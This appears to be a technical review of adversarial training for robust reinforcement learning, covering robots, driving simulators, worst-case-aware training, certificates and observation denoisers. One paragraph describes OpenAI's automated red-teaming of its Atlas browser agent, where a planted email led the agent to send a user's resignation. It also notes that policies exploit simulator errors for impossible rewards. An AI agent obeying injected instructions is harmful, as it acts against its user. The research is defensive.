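In total, failures dropped from 36 in 100 attempts to 10. Many of the earlier falls happened where two terrains met, at ridges too thin for the robot's sensors to map. In a separate test, the robot had to imitate a 48-second dance. The policy trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds, but the adversarially trained one finished. These are the strongest physical results for simulated attacks so far. However, the adversarial phase started from a policy that had already learned to walk, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

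Maslennikov and colleagues used much the same attack channels as the ANYmal study to train TopA, a robot 70 centimetres tall that weighs 20 kilograms. The walking policy first trained for 1,000 iterations without an attacker. The attacker and the policy then took turns training for 200 iterations each, five times over. The researchers tested the result in simulation by randomly disturbing the robot's speed and turning commands. At the highest level of disturbance, the robot stayed up in 73% of runs, compared with 12% for a policy trained without an attacker. Both policies also completed a real indoor course of about 100 metres, with tiles, wooden floors and narrow corridors. The adversarially trained policy took 3.1 minutes and the other took about 6. With the adversarially trained policy, the robot also walked for 40 minutes at public demonstrations without needing anyone to intervene.

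A third policy failed the course. On the real TopA, rods connect each knee to the ankle, so the two joints affect each other, but this policy had trained on a common simplified model that treats them as independent. In a simulated test with constant pushes lasting up to 10 seconds, it stayed up for an average of 4.77 seconds. Correcting the model raised this to 8.48 seconds, and adding the attacker raised it to 9.71. The 10-second limit makes the attacker's contribution look smaller than it was, but the accurate leg model clearly mattered a great deal. The experiment did not include an attacker with the simplified model, so it does not show whether adversarial training would have made up for the modelling error.

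### When the simulator is wrong

The simplified model of TopA is an example of the gap between simulation and reality, which *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines as

gap = performance in the simulator − performance on the real machine

for the same policy and the same measure. If a robot crosses a staircase in 95% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. The survey attributes such gaps to errors in what the robot perceives and errors in how its actions affect the world.

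Random settings close only part of the gap. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows why by rewriting the robot's equation of motion. It treats a change in mass, friction or any other setting as an extra torque on each joint, much as RARL treats errors in the model as forces. Domain randomisation can protect the robot from a real-world discrepancy only if some combination of settings produces the same extra torque, and often none does. A simulator's model of the motors may be too simple to reproduce the lag in a joint's gears or the way friction changes as the joint starts to move. Some simulators also don't allow changes to the softness of the ground contact during training.

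Cha and colleagues therefore add the extra torques directly. A small neural network calculates them from the robot's state. It gets new random weights at the start of every run and is never trained to make the robot fall. They report that this made their humanoid (180 centimetres, 100 kilograms) more robust than existing methods did, both in simulation and in reality. Some of the benefit of an attacker may therefore come from disturbances that depend on what the robot is doing. But the random weights are not chosen to produce the worst case, and the method still covers only errors that behave like torques.

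An attacker searches for whatever makes the simulated robot fail, including mistakes in the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning policies similarly find tiny inaccuracies in a learned simulator and use them to earn rewards that would be impossible in reality. A simulator that predicts 99% of events correctly can still be wrong about one crucial event, and a policy can learn to cause that event repeatedly. In the same way, if the simulated foot slips too easily at a certain angle, an attacker may keep forcing the robot into that angle, and the agent spends its training on a fall that could not happen in reality.

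The opposite error, a simulated foot that grips too well, is worse because the attacker finds no slips and the agent never learns to handle a real one. *SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing automated driving systems, distinguishes failures that appear only in a low-fidelity simulator, which waste effort, from those that appear only in a high-fidelity one, which low-fidelity testing would miss. It therefore switches to the high-fidelity simulator wherever the two are likely to give different results.

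Engineers can filter out many of the false alarms. The method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) repeats each failure in three simulators and counts it as valid only if it occurs in all of them. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) proposed searching for failures in a fast, low-fidelity simulator and using them as starting points for a search in a high-fidelity one. Neither method reveals a danger that every simulator leaves out. For instance, many simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, and *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows how to design objects whose slight flexibility makes them move differently than such a simulator predicts.

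*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that an attacker could also exploit the gap by choosing surfaces, lighting or loads that are safe in the simulator but dangerous in reality. Training against simulated attacks does not directly protect against this, because it covers only the channels that the engineers thought to include. For example, the ANYmal attacker never falsified the 208 readings that describe the terrain, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. The thin ridges in the G1 tests suggest that training on one channel can sometimes help with a problem in another, but engineers cannot rely on this.

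### Virtual traffic for real cars

Driving has the same problem as walking, except that the most important disturbances come from other road users. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned attacker with falsification, a technique that searches for situations in which a system breaks a written safety rule. Their rule was that the car must never hit the vehicle ahead or drive backwards. Training worked as follows:

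1. The agent learned to drive for 200,000 steps without an attacker.
2. The software proposed starting positions, speeds and accelerations for the vehicle ahead, and simulated how the agent responded.
3. It scored each proposal by how close the agent came to breaking the rule.
4. It kept the most dangerous proposals, generated similar ones and repeated the search.
5. The agent trained on the results, and after every ten iterations the software searched again.

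The vehicle ahead always started far enough away for a good driver to avoid a crash. With equal brakes that slow both cars by 10 metres per second squared, the required distance in metres is

(v₁² − v₂²) / 20 + 0.3 × v₁

where v₁ is the agent's speed, v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead and 0.3 seconds is the reaction time. An agent driving at 30 metres per second behind a vehicle at 20 would start at least 34 metres back. This avoids the impossible tasks that can ruin training against an unrestricted attacker.

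Wang and colleagues tested the agents in 28,037 simulated situations in which the vehicle ahead accelerated and braked like real cars on German motorways. The table gives the share that ended in a collision, averaged over ten training runs per method:

| Training | Braking assistant | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attacker | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| RARL | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0% |

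For the braking assistant, that is a drop from about 1,290 collisions to four. The researchers attribute RARL's weaker results to its attacker being trained to lower rewards rather than create dangerous situations. That fits the cruise control, which was also penalized for driving too close or too slowly, but not the braking assistant. The braking assistant lost reward only for collisions and reversing, so RARL's attacker was already trained to cause those failures. A more likely reason is that the falsification method measures near misses, while RARL's attacker receives no reward until a failure occurs. The simulation was very simple, with a single straight lane and cars that moved like points, so these collision rates do not apply to real traffic.

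Researchers at the University of Michigan test a real automated car against simulated attackers. The university's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how the car drives on a closed track among virtual vehicles. The researchers used machine learning to train the virtual drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as running a red light. To make this efficient, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and their colleagues removed the long uneventful stretches from the driving data, which the university says cut the distance needed for testing by 99.99%. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the software sends the car the positions and speeds of the virtual vehicles and feeds the car's movements back into the simulation, so the car and the virtual vehicles can react to each other.

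Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this set-up to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In pure simulation, they estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They then ran it in a Lincoln MKZ on the track, where it had several kinds of virtual crash that matched those in the simulation. In one, a virtual vehicle ran a red light and the car braked too late. The same test with a real vehicle on a public road could have killed someone.

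The agreement between the track and the simulator is encouraging but incomplete. The researchers fed the positions of the virtual vehicles directly into the driving software, so the car did not have to recognise them with its cameras. They call the gap between simulation and reality one of the biggest remaining challenges, mainly because of simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people.

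These were tests of finished systems, but the same set-up could also collect attacked rollouts for training. Feng, quoted in the university's account, expects such virtual attackers to speed up training. The set-up would prevent collisions with other road users, but a car that swerves to avoid a virtual vehicle can still hit a real wall. It would not help a walking robot much, because a false reading can still make the robot lose its balance and fall.

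### Simulated attacks on browsing agents

Developers of language-model agents use a similar approach. An agent that reads web pages and emails for its user may come across text planted to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker proposes an attack, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker uses that response to improve its next attempt. In one example, the agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

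Because the attacks run in a simulator, nobody loses a job, and the tests avoid accidents like those agents have caused on live websites. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that succeed, and by December 2025 it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. The company's account does not include the attacks' success rates before and after this training, so the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI expects attackers to adapt and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

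## The case for calculating the worst case without an attacker

Attacking the agent in simulation requires a good simulator and an attacker that learns from millions of simulated steps. When the threat is a false sensor reading, the engineer may need neither. A false reading does harm only through the action it triggers, so the engineer can use the policy network to calculate which actions an attacker could trigger in each state, and the agent's ordinary experience to estimate how much harm each would do. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a training method called WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. The method builds on smoothing, which is older and simpler.

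### Smoothing the policy

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues justified the smoothing penalty on sharp changes in action with a bound that holds for any policy:

largest loss of return under attack ≤ C × largest change in the policy's choice of actions

C = 2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × the largest possible reward

The change is the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much probability moves from some actions to others. If no false reading within the budget can move any probability, the attacker can do no harm. But the bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 19,800, although the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can move less than about 0.5% of the probability.

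Their version for PPO, called SA-PPO, adds this penalty to the usual training objective, multiplied by a weight κ:

penalty = ½ × the sum over all motors of (change in average torque)² / (variance of the torque)

The penalty depends on the change caused by the worst false observation within ε. Suppose that observation shifts a motor's average torque by 0.05. If the policy normally varies this torque with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is ½ × 0.05² / 0.1² = 0.125. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the penalty is only 0.005, because the shift is small compared with the policy's normal variation.

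The software calculates the penalty from observations of an undisturbed run, so the robot never acts on a false reading. The software can look for the worst false observation with a gradient search, much like the gradient attack, but the search may miss it. Alternatively, it can calculate an upper limit on the penalty for any false observation and train the policy to lower that limit.

The penalty is different for other algorithms. For DDPG, whose policies are deterministic, it is the distance between the actions chosen from the true and the altered observations. SA-DQN adapts the method to deep Q-networks (DQN), which pick the action with the highest Q value from a short list, such as the buttons of a video game. Its penalty applies when a false image could give another action a higher Q value than the best one. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, trains the network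 on a loss calculated from bounds on its output.

Smoothing worked well against the attacks known in 2020. On the simulated robot Humanoid, the strongest of them cut an ordinary PPO agent's reward from 5,271 to 884. An agent smoothed with the gradient search earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack. On Hopper, smoothing raised the reward under attack from 733 to 1,403, less than half of the reward without an attack. None of these tests included a learned attacker.

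### How to bound a network's output

The ball of permitted observations contains infinitely many points, so the software cannot try them all. Instead, it passes a range of values through the policy network, layer by layer. Interval bound propagation does this with the least computation.

Suppose a tiny network receives one reading, x = 0.6, with an attack budget of 0.1, so the policy may see anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Its first unit calculates 2x and its second passes on x. The output is the first unit minus the second:

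first unit: between 1.0 and 1.4

second unit: between 0.5 and 0.7

output: between 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9

The true output is 2x − x = x, which lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The calculated range always contains the true one, but here it is three times as wide because the method ignores that both units depend on the same reading. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. More careful methods track some of these connections and give tighter ranges. According to Liang and colleagues, efficient versions take only a fixed multiple of the time the network needs to choose an action.

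For an agent that picks from a list of actions, the software bounds the Q value of each action. Suppose that under all permitted false images, the Q value of "left" is between 3 and 5, "right" between 4 and 6, and "stay" between 1 and 2. An attacker might make the agent go left or right but can't make it stay, because the Q value of "stay" is always lower than the other two.

An agent can be robust even if the bounds cannot prove it. Zhang and colleagues used the gradient search to smooth an agent that played Pong. The agent kept the maximum score of 21 under attack, but the bounds could not guarantee that even one of its actions would stay the same.

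### Smooth policies with fragile plans

Smoothing can make an agent steadier on a risky route, but it doesn't make the agent choose a safer one. In an example from Liang and colleagues, one route home runs so close to a bomb that a single small wrong step is enough to reach it.

Results from the video game BankHeist show a similar weakness. An SA-DQN agent scored 1,245 points without an attack and 1,176 under a gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range. PA-AD, an attack that learns which wrong actions do the most harm in the long run, reduced the score to 489 under the same pixel limit. An engineer who had tested the agent with only the gradient attack might have wrongly concluded that it was almost immune. The RADIAL agent also scored 1,176 under the gradient attack, and 508 under PA-AD.

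To avoid the route beside the bomb, the agent needs to estimate how much a wrong step would reduce its future reward. ATLA gets this estimate by letting an attacker cause wrong steps, while WocaR-RL calculates it without an attacker.

### How WocaR-RL estimates the worst case

The calculation starts with the set of actions that an attacker could trigger in state s:

A(s) = all actions a for which π(ŝ) = a for some false observation ŝ in B(s)

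The network bounds give a slightly larger set that is certain to contain this one. For a robot, the larger set is a range of torques for each motor.

The next step is to estimate the worst-attack value, Q_w(s, a). This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and the strongest attacker falsifies all its later readings. The software estimates it with the worst-attack Bellman operator, a rule that calculates a new target from the reward r and the next state s′:

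target = r + γ × the lowest Q_w(s′, a′) among all actions a′ in A(s′)

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In the next state, the policy's intended action is worth 10, but a nearby action that makes the robot stumble is worth 4. If a false reading within the budget can trigger the stumble, the target is

1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

If smoothing has made the policy so steady that no permitted reading can trigger it, the target is

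1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

The agent can therefore raise its worst-attack value by becoming steadier in dangerous states or by staying away from them.

The software calculated the 10 and the 4 by the same rule, so unlike ordinary Q values, they already account for attacks at later steps. Liang and colleagues proved that applying the rule repeatedly to every state and action makes the estimates converge to the true worst case. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the error remains after 44 rounds.

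This method can also use recordings of undisturbed runs, which are not enough to train a learned attacker. A torque has the same effect on the robot whether the agent applies it because of a false reading or a correct one. If the agent has tried similar torques in similar states, the recorded rewards show how much they reduce the reward. The estimate is less reliable for actions the agent has never tried, which is probably why Tessler and colleagues still needed live interference for their probabilistic attack. Smoothing also helps, because it keeps the actions an attacker can trigger close to those the agent normally takes.

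### Training with the worst-attack critic

For large tasks, a neural network called the worst-attack critic learns to predict Q_w. Training with PPO repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs undisturbed, and the software records the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded next state, the software bounds the torques that an attacker could trigger.
3. It searches this range for the torque that the critic considers worst, using 50 steps of gradient descent.
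4. It calculates the target and adjusts the critic to predict it more closely.
5. It updates the policy to increase both its ordinary return and its worst-attack value, with a smoothing penalty.

The search in step 3 takes 18% of the training time. In step 5, the engineer sets the weight of the worst-attack value. With a higher weight, the agent earns more reward when it is attacked but less when it isn't. Liang and colleagues start with a weight of zero and raise it during training so the agent learns the task first.

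They also make the smoothing penalty stricter in critical states, where a wrong action costs most. The weight of a state is

w(s) = the highest Q(s, a) − the lowest Q(s, a), over all actions a

If the best action in a state is worth 10 and the worst is worth 4, the state has a weight of 6. If the values are 10 and 9.5, the weight is 0.5, so the same change in the policy's output counts one twelfth as much. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the next move hardly matters. PPO has no ordinary Q function, so the PPO version uses V(s) minus the lowest worst-attack value. The weighting improved robustness on all four simulated robots and also helped when added to SA-PPO.

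### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the agents with random noise, the gradient attack, Robust Sarsa, the original learned attacker and PA-AD. They trained 100 attackers of each learned type and reported the most damaging. The table gives the nominal reward first and the lowest reward under attack second:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
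| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-RL had the highest worst-case reward on every robot, though its lead of 178 points on Ant was smaller than the variation between test runs. On Walker2d, its worst-case reward was about 20% higher than PA-ATLA's. The PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d hopped on one leg, which might be a trick against the attacker it had trained with, while the WocaR-RL agent lowered its body.

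Liang and colleagues say that their method, WocaR-RL, needs about half as many training steps as ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and Half Cheetah. Their settings suggest a larger saving, since WocaR-RL used 2 million steps, while ATLA used 5 million for its agent and needs another 5 million for its attacker. For a real Hopper, this would mean about 4.4 hours of undisturbed running instead of 22 hours under attack.

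On BankHeist, WocaR-RL scored 754 points under PA-AD, compared with 489 for SA-DQN and 508 for RADIAL. It also did best on another game, RoadRunner, but its score still fell from 44,156 to 8,239. The researchers also compared WocaR-RL with PA-ATLA on BankHeist, training both with a different learning algorithm from the one in the first comparison. WocaR-RL kept 879 points and PA-ATLA 757, so on this game the agent did not need live attacks to become robust.

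A later comparison was much less favourable. Nakanishi and colleagues trained the agents again in 2025 and used both PPO and SAC to train the attackers. These are the lowest rewards under any attack:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
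| WocaR-RL | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |

WocaR-RL was clearly best on Walker2d but worst on Half Cheetah and Ant, where even smoothing alone did better. The additional SAC attackers explain only part of the drop from its original results. Without them, its lowest scores would have been 2,630 on Half Cheetah and 896 on Ant, still well below the original ones. The Half Cheetah agent also scored lower without an attack, at 4,388 points instead of 6,032. So WocaR-RL can match or beat training against a live attacker, but its results seem to depend heavily on the task and the details of training.

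### Newer methods without a learned attacker

Nakanishi and colleagues call their own method, which derives the attacker from the agent's Q function, VALT, for virtual alternative training. Its attacker doesn't always choose the worst reading. One version draws false readings from the permitted set with probabilities proportional to

exp(−V(s, ŝ) / α)

where V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected return if it sees ŝ in the true state s. If one reading leads to a return of 10 and another to 4, and α = 3, the attacker chooses the second with a probability of 88%. A smaller α makes the attack harsher. The researchers believe that this milder opponent makes training more stable, which is also the idea behind QARL.

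This version's lowest scores under attack were 2,986 on Hopper, 4,981 on Walker2d, 3,584 on Half Cheetah and 2,757 on Ant, after 0.5 to 3 million training steps. Some of the benefit comes from the underlying algorithm, SAC. On Hopper, an ordinary SAC agent with no defence still scored 2,979 under attack. Both this version of VALT and a second one would still expose a real robot to false readings, because the agent acts on altered readings for at least part of its data collection. The second version uses random errors for this, since calculating a deliberate attack at every step would take too long.

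*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) argues that preparing for the worst case at every step makes agents too cautious. It defines adversarial counterfactual error as the difference between the return a policy would earn without an attack and the return it earns under one. The agent learns to keep this error small while earning a high ordinary return.

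The agent cannot know the true state under attack, so the method estimates how likely each nearby state is. It assumes that an attacker prefers readings that change the agent's action a lot. For each possible true state, it calculates

score = change in action caused by the reading received / largest change an attacker could have caused

Suppose the score is 0.9 for one state and 0.05 for another. In the second state, an attacker would have had a much better option than the reading the agent received, so that state is less likely. The software turns the scores into probabilities of 70% and 30%. It then compares the reward the agent would expect if the reading were true with the average reward over the likely states. If these are 5 and 3, the error for this step is 2. The software adds the discounted errors of later steps, and PPO subtracts a multiple of the total from its usual measure of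 how good an action was.

In Belaire and colleagues' tests with PA-AD, the method beat WocaR-RL on all four robots, scoring 4,931 points against 3,895 on Walker2d and 2,580 against 2,387 on Hopper. But they trained their attackers for only 500 runs each, and WocaR-RL scored far higher on Walker2d than the 2,722 it had kept in the original tests. The attacks may therefore have been too weak to reveal the worst case.

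They also tested the methods against a gradient attack on a simulated motorway. An ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 24.8 to 13.6, WocaR-RL's from 21.5 to 6.2 and RADIAL's from 28.6 to 2.4. The new method's score fell only from 23.8 to 23.2. PPO's results varied widely, and WocaR-RL and RADIAL did slightly better than PPO on a second driving task. Still, the motorway results show that a defence developed on walking robots can fail badly elsewhere.

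Protected, a method that Liu, Deng and colleagues published in 2024, prepares several policies in advance and learns which to use once the attacks begin. On Half Cheetah, it scored 4,411 points under the PA-AD attack, but only 2,331 without this second learning stage. Belaire and colleagues object that the second stage takes 800 complete runs against the attacker, which would be unacceptable for a self-driving car. These runs expose the agent to the live failures that the other methods try to avoid.

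### What the calculation cannot remove

WocaR-RL removes the danger of the attacks but not the danger of ordinary exploration. Exploration would still make a real robot fall many times, and it would be unacceptable for an insulin pump.

Loose network bounds also make the agent too pessimistic. In the worked example, the bounds might include the stumble even though no permitted reading could trigger it. The target would then be 4.6 instead of 10, and the agent might avoid a safe state. Liang and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds could improve their method.

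The critic can also be too optimistic. In theory, using too large a set of actions can only lower the estimate, but the critic is a neural network that learns from limited data, and the search for the worst torque may not find it. In the experiments, the critic's estimates rose and fell with the agent's actual reward under attack, but on a different scale. An engineer can use them to tell whether training is making the agent more robust, but not how much reward it would keep under attack.

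Finally, the engineer has to know what the attacker can do. The experiments assume a fixed ε that limits the change to each reading, so they do not include an attacker who puts a sticker over part of a camera image. The method extends easily to action attacks, because the engineer can specify directly which actions the attacker could force. A push on the robot's torso is harder to include because it changes the next state itself, and experience collected without pushes may not show what happens afterwards.

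### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can push the agent below some level of performance. CARRL, a method from 2020, uses network bounds to find the lowest value each action could have when the reading may be false, and chooses the action with the highest such value. This can make the agent very cautious. When Belaire and colleagues tested CARRL on the video game Freeway, it earned 18.5 points without an attack, while most of the other defences earned more than 30. A guarantee for each action also doesn't guarantee the return, because an action that seems safe now may lead to a state where later attacks do more harm.

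Researchers therefore turned to randomised smoothing, which they had first used to certify image classifiers. The software adds random noise from a bell curve to every observation before the policy sees it. A false reading shifts the centre of the curve, but if the shift is small compared with the noise, the two curves overlap so much that the policy usually behaves as before. For a shift of length ε and noise with standard deviation σ, the attack can move at most this share of the probability:

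2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the share is about 20%. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000 and the noisy policy averages 900, its average under attack cannot fall below about 900 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 700. With ε = 0.4, the share is 68% and the guaranteed average only about 220. The engineer can calculate this floor without running a single attack.

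*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how such certificates developed. Kumar and colleagues published one for the total reward in 2021. CROP followed in 2022 and could certify both single actions and total reward. ReCePS (2024) treats finding the lower bound as an optimisation problem and allows several ways of measuring the budget.

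All three concern the average return, which can hide rare disasters. In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended ReCePS to a score that also penalises variation:

score = (1/β) × log of the average of exp(β × return), with β below 0

Suppose one policy always earns 4, while another earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 5, but with β = −0.5 it scores only about 1.4, while the first scores 4. To certify a policy, the software runs it many times with random noise but no attacker, solves an optimisation problem with two unknowns and subtracts a margin for chance. The result is a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence.

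The researchers tested this on a simulated lunar lander, a cart that balances a pole and a machine that wears out. Agents that avoided risk during training generally had higher floors than ordinary ones, especially with large attack budgets. On the lunar lander, the floor rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8, because the agent became too cautious. In the machine-repair task, some caution helps because a cautious agent repairs the machine early, so it will usually make the same decision even if the reading slightly understates the wear. If it is too cautious, it wastes money on repairs.

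The proof assumes that the attacker falsifies only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues showed that the worst attack has this form for their own certificate, but Li and colleagues assume it, arguing that an early error affects everything that follows. The floor is therefore less certain against an attacker who keeps changing the readings.

Their budget also covers the whole run, while the experiments on walking robots allow a new error at every step. An attacker who shifts all 17 of Half Cheetah's readings by 0.15 for 1,000 steps uses a total budget of 0.15 × √17,000, or about 20, measured as a straight-line distance. With σ = 0.2, the formula allows such an attacker to move practically all of the probability, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Limiting the share to 38% would require noise with a standard deviation of about 20, and no robot could run with that much noise on readings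 that normally vary by 1.

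## The case for attacking recorded data instead of the running agent

WocaR-RL trains a robot without attacking it, but the robot still has to explore while it learns. An engineer who already has a working policy, or a good set of recordings, can avoid the exploration too. Xiong and colleagues record a finished policy as it runs, falsify the recordings on a computer, and use them to train a defence that repairs false readings before they reach the policy. Other researchers train the policy itself on attacked recordings. Either way, no machine acts on a false reading during training, so the attacks cannot break anything.

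### Detecting and repairing false readings

Xiong and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and place two neural networks between it and the sensors. The detector judges whether an observation is false, and the denoiser estimates the true one. At every step of a run, the system works as follows:

1. The sensors deliver an observation, which an attacker may have altered.
2. The detector compares it with a reconstruction based on the run so far.
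3. If the two are close, the policy receives the observation unchanged.
4. If they differ too much, the policy receives the denoiser's estimate instead.

Both networks are recurrent variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from that list. The list holds limited information, so the network has to learn regularities in its training data, such as which joint angles usually occur together. It rebuilds familiar observations well and strange ones badly. In a variational autoencoder, the network outputs a bell curve for each number in the list and draws the number at random from that curve. A recurrent network also carries information forward from earlier observations, so it can detect a reading that would be normal at another moment but does not fit the previous ones.

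The detector learns only from clean data. It raises an alarm when

largest difference between any reading and its reconstruction > C

Suppose C is 0.08, and an attacker changes the normalised angle of Half Cheetah's back thigh from 0.60 to 0.70. If the detector reconstructs 0.61, the altered and reconstructed values differ by 0.09, which is more than C, so the detector raises an alarm. Xiong and colleagues set C separately for each detector. They first made sure that the detector missed almost no attacks, then reduced false alarms as far as possible.

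The denoiser needs pairs of false and true observations, which the software produces from recordings:

1. The finished policy runs undisturbed 10,000 times, or 20,000 times for Ant and Humanoid, and the software saves 1,000 observations from each run.
2. For these observations, the software calculates false versions with the gradient attack on the policy and with the attack through Q.
3. The denoiser learns to turn the false observations back into the true ones and to reproduce clean observations.

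The researchers can also add a smoothing penalty like the one in SA-PPO. They treat the denoiser and the policy as a single network and penalize changes in its actions under attack, but adjust only the denoiser's weights. They proved that if the policy's actions never jump abruptly, the loss of return is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error. They give no value for the constant, so an engineer cannot use this result to calculate how accurate a denoiser must be.

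The learned attacker and the enchanting attack both require running the agent under attack, and Xiong and colleagues used them only for testing. The tests therefore show whether a denoiser trained on two simpler attacks can also undo these two.

For Hopper, 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps take about as long as ATLA's whole training, and training the original policy takes additional time. The method therefore does not save running time, but the robot spends those hours hopping normally.

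### Results on ten policies

Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on Hopper, Walker2d, Half Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each robot, they trained one policy with PPO and took another, trained with TD3, from a public collection. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG.

Without an attack, the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward. The detectors classified at least 95% of clean observations correctly, so the denoiser seldom interfered. Under attack, the detectors missed fewer than 4% of the false observations. The denoiser repaired observations well but left some error, which averaged about 0.05 on Half Cheetah under the gradient attack with a budget of 0.15.

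That was enough to prevent most of the damage on some robots. The undefended TD3 policy for Half Cheetah earned between 1,017 and 1,802 points under the four attacks, and the defended one earned between 8,174 and 8,946. The next table compares the defence with ATLA. The first number is the average reward over the four attacks, and the second is the lowest.

| Task | ATLA | PPO with the defence | TD3 with the defence |
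|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,192 / 1,761 | 3,001 / 2,615 | 2,912 / 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 1,988 / 1,430 | 2,414 / 1,393 | 4,411 / 4,005 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,104 / 4,617 | 4,644 / 3,765 | 8,607 / 8,174 |
| Ant | 4,310 / 3,765 | 4,129 / 1,042 | 3,298 / 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 3,311 / 2,719 | 2,999 / 1,695 | 4,786 / 4,042 |

The defence had a higher average than ATLA in six of the ten comparisons and a higher worst case in five. Xiong and colleagues call this surprising because their method never runs the agent under attack during training. They conclude that the two approaches are comparable.

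The result looks weaker when the comparison is limited to PPO, the learning algorithm ATLA is built on. Among the five PPO policies, the defence beat ATLA's average on only Hopper and Walker2d, and its worst case on only Hopper. The other four wins on each measure came from TD3 policies, some of which were much better to begin with. On Half Cheetah, the TD3 policy earned about 9,800 points without an attack or a defence, while the ATLA agent earned 6,294.

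An engineer may still care more about the final reward than about a fair comparison of methods. A denoiser can protect any finished policy, including the best one available. The TD3 results are therefore a good argument for using the defence in practice, but they are poor evidence that training on attacked recordings is as effective as training on attacked rollouts.

The defense failed most clearly on Ant, where the defended PPO policy earned 5,404 points under the gradient attack but only 1,042 under the attack through Q, even though the denoiser had trained on both. Six of the ten defended policies had their worst result under one of the two attacks in the training data. So the denoiser generalized well to the other two attacks, and unfamiliarity was not its main weakness.

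The experiment favoured the defence in two ways. On Walker2d, the attack budget was 0.1, twice what Zhang and colleagues had used to train ATLA. The ATLA agent's reward without an attack was almost the same as in their paper (3,819 and 3,842), which suggests that it was the original agent and had never trained for the larger budget. ATLA was also an easier target because its agent is a single network, so attacking the policy meant attacking the whole agent. The defended policies had a detector and a denoiser as well, but the attackers did not know about these and targeted only the policy.

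### Attackers who know about the defence

Xiong and colleagues therefore ran a second test with adaptive attacks. The attacker had access to the detector and denoiser, and looked for readings that would mislead both the denoiser and the policy without being detected. For the learned attack, they trained a new attacker against the complete defended agent.

The largest loss was 28%, for the TD3 policy on Ant under the gradient attack. Even if the attacker always picks the more damaging version of each attack, the defence beats ATLA on six averages and five worst cases.

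However, the adaptive attacks were probably far from the strongest possible. In 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack, the defended policy earned more under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one, by up to 63%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can ignore the extra knowledge. Xiong and colleagues attribute these increases to the randomness in the two networks and the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector at the same time.

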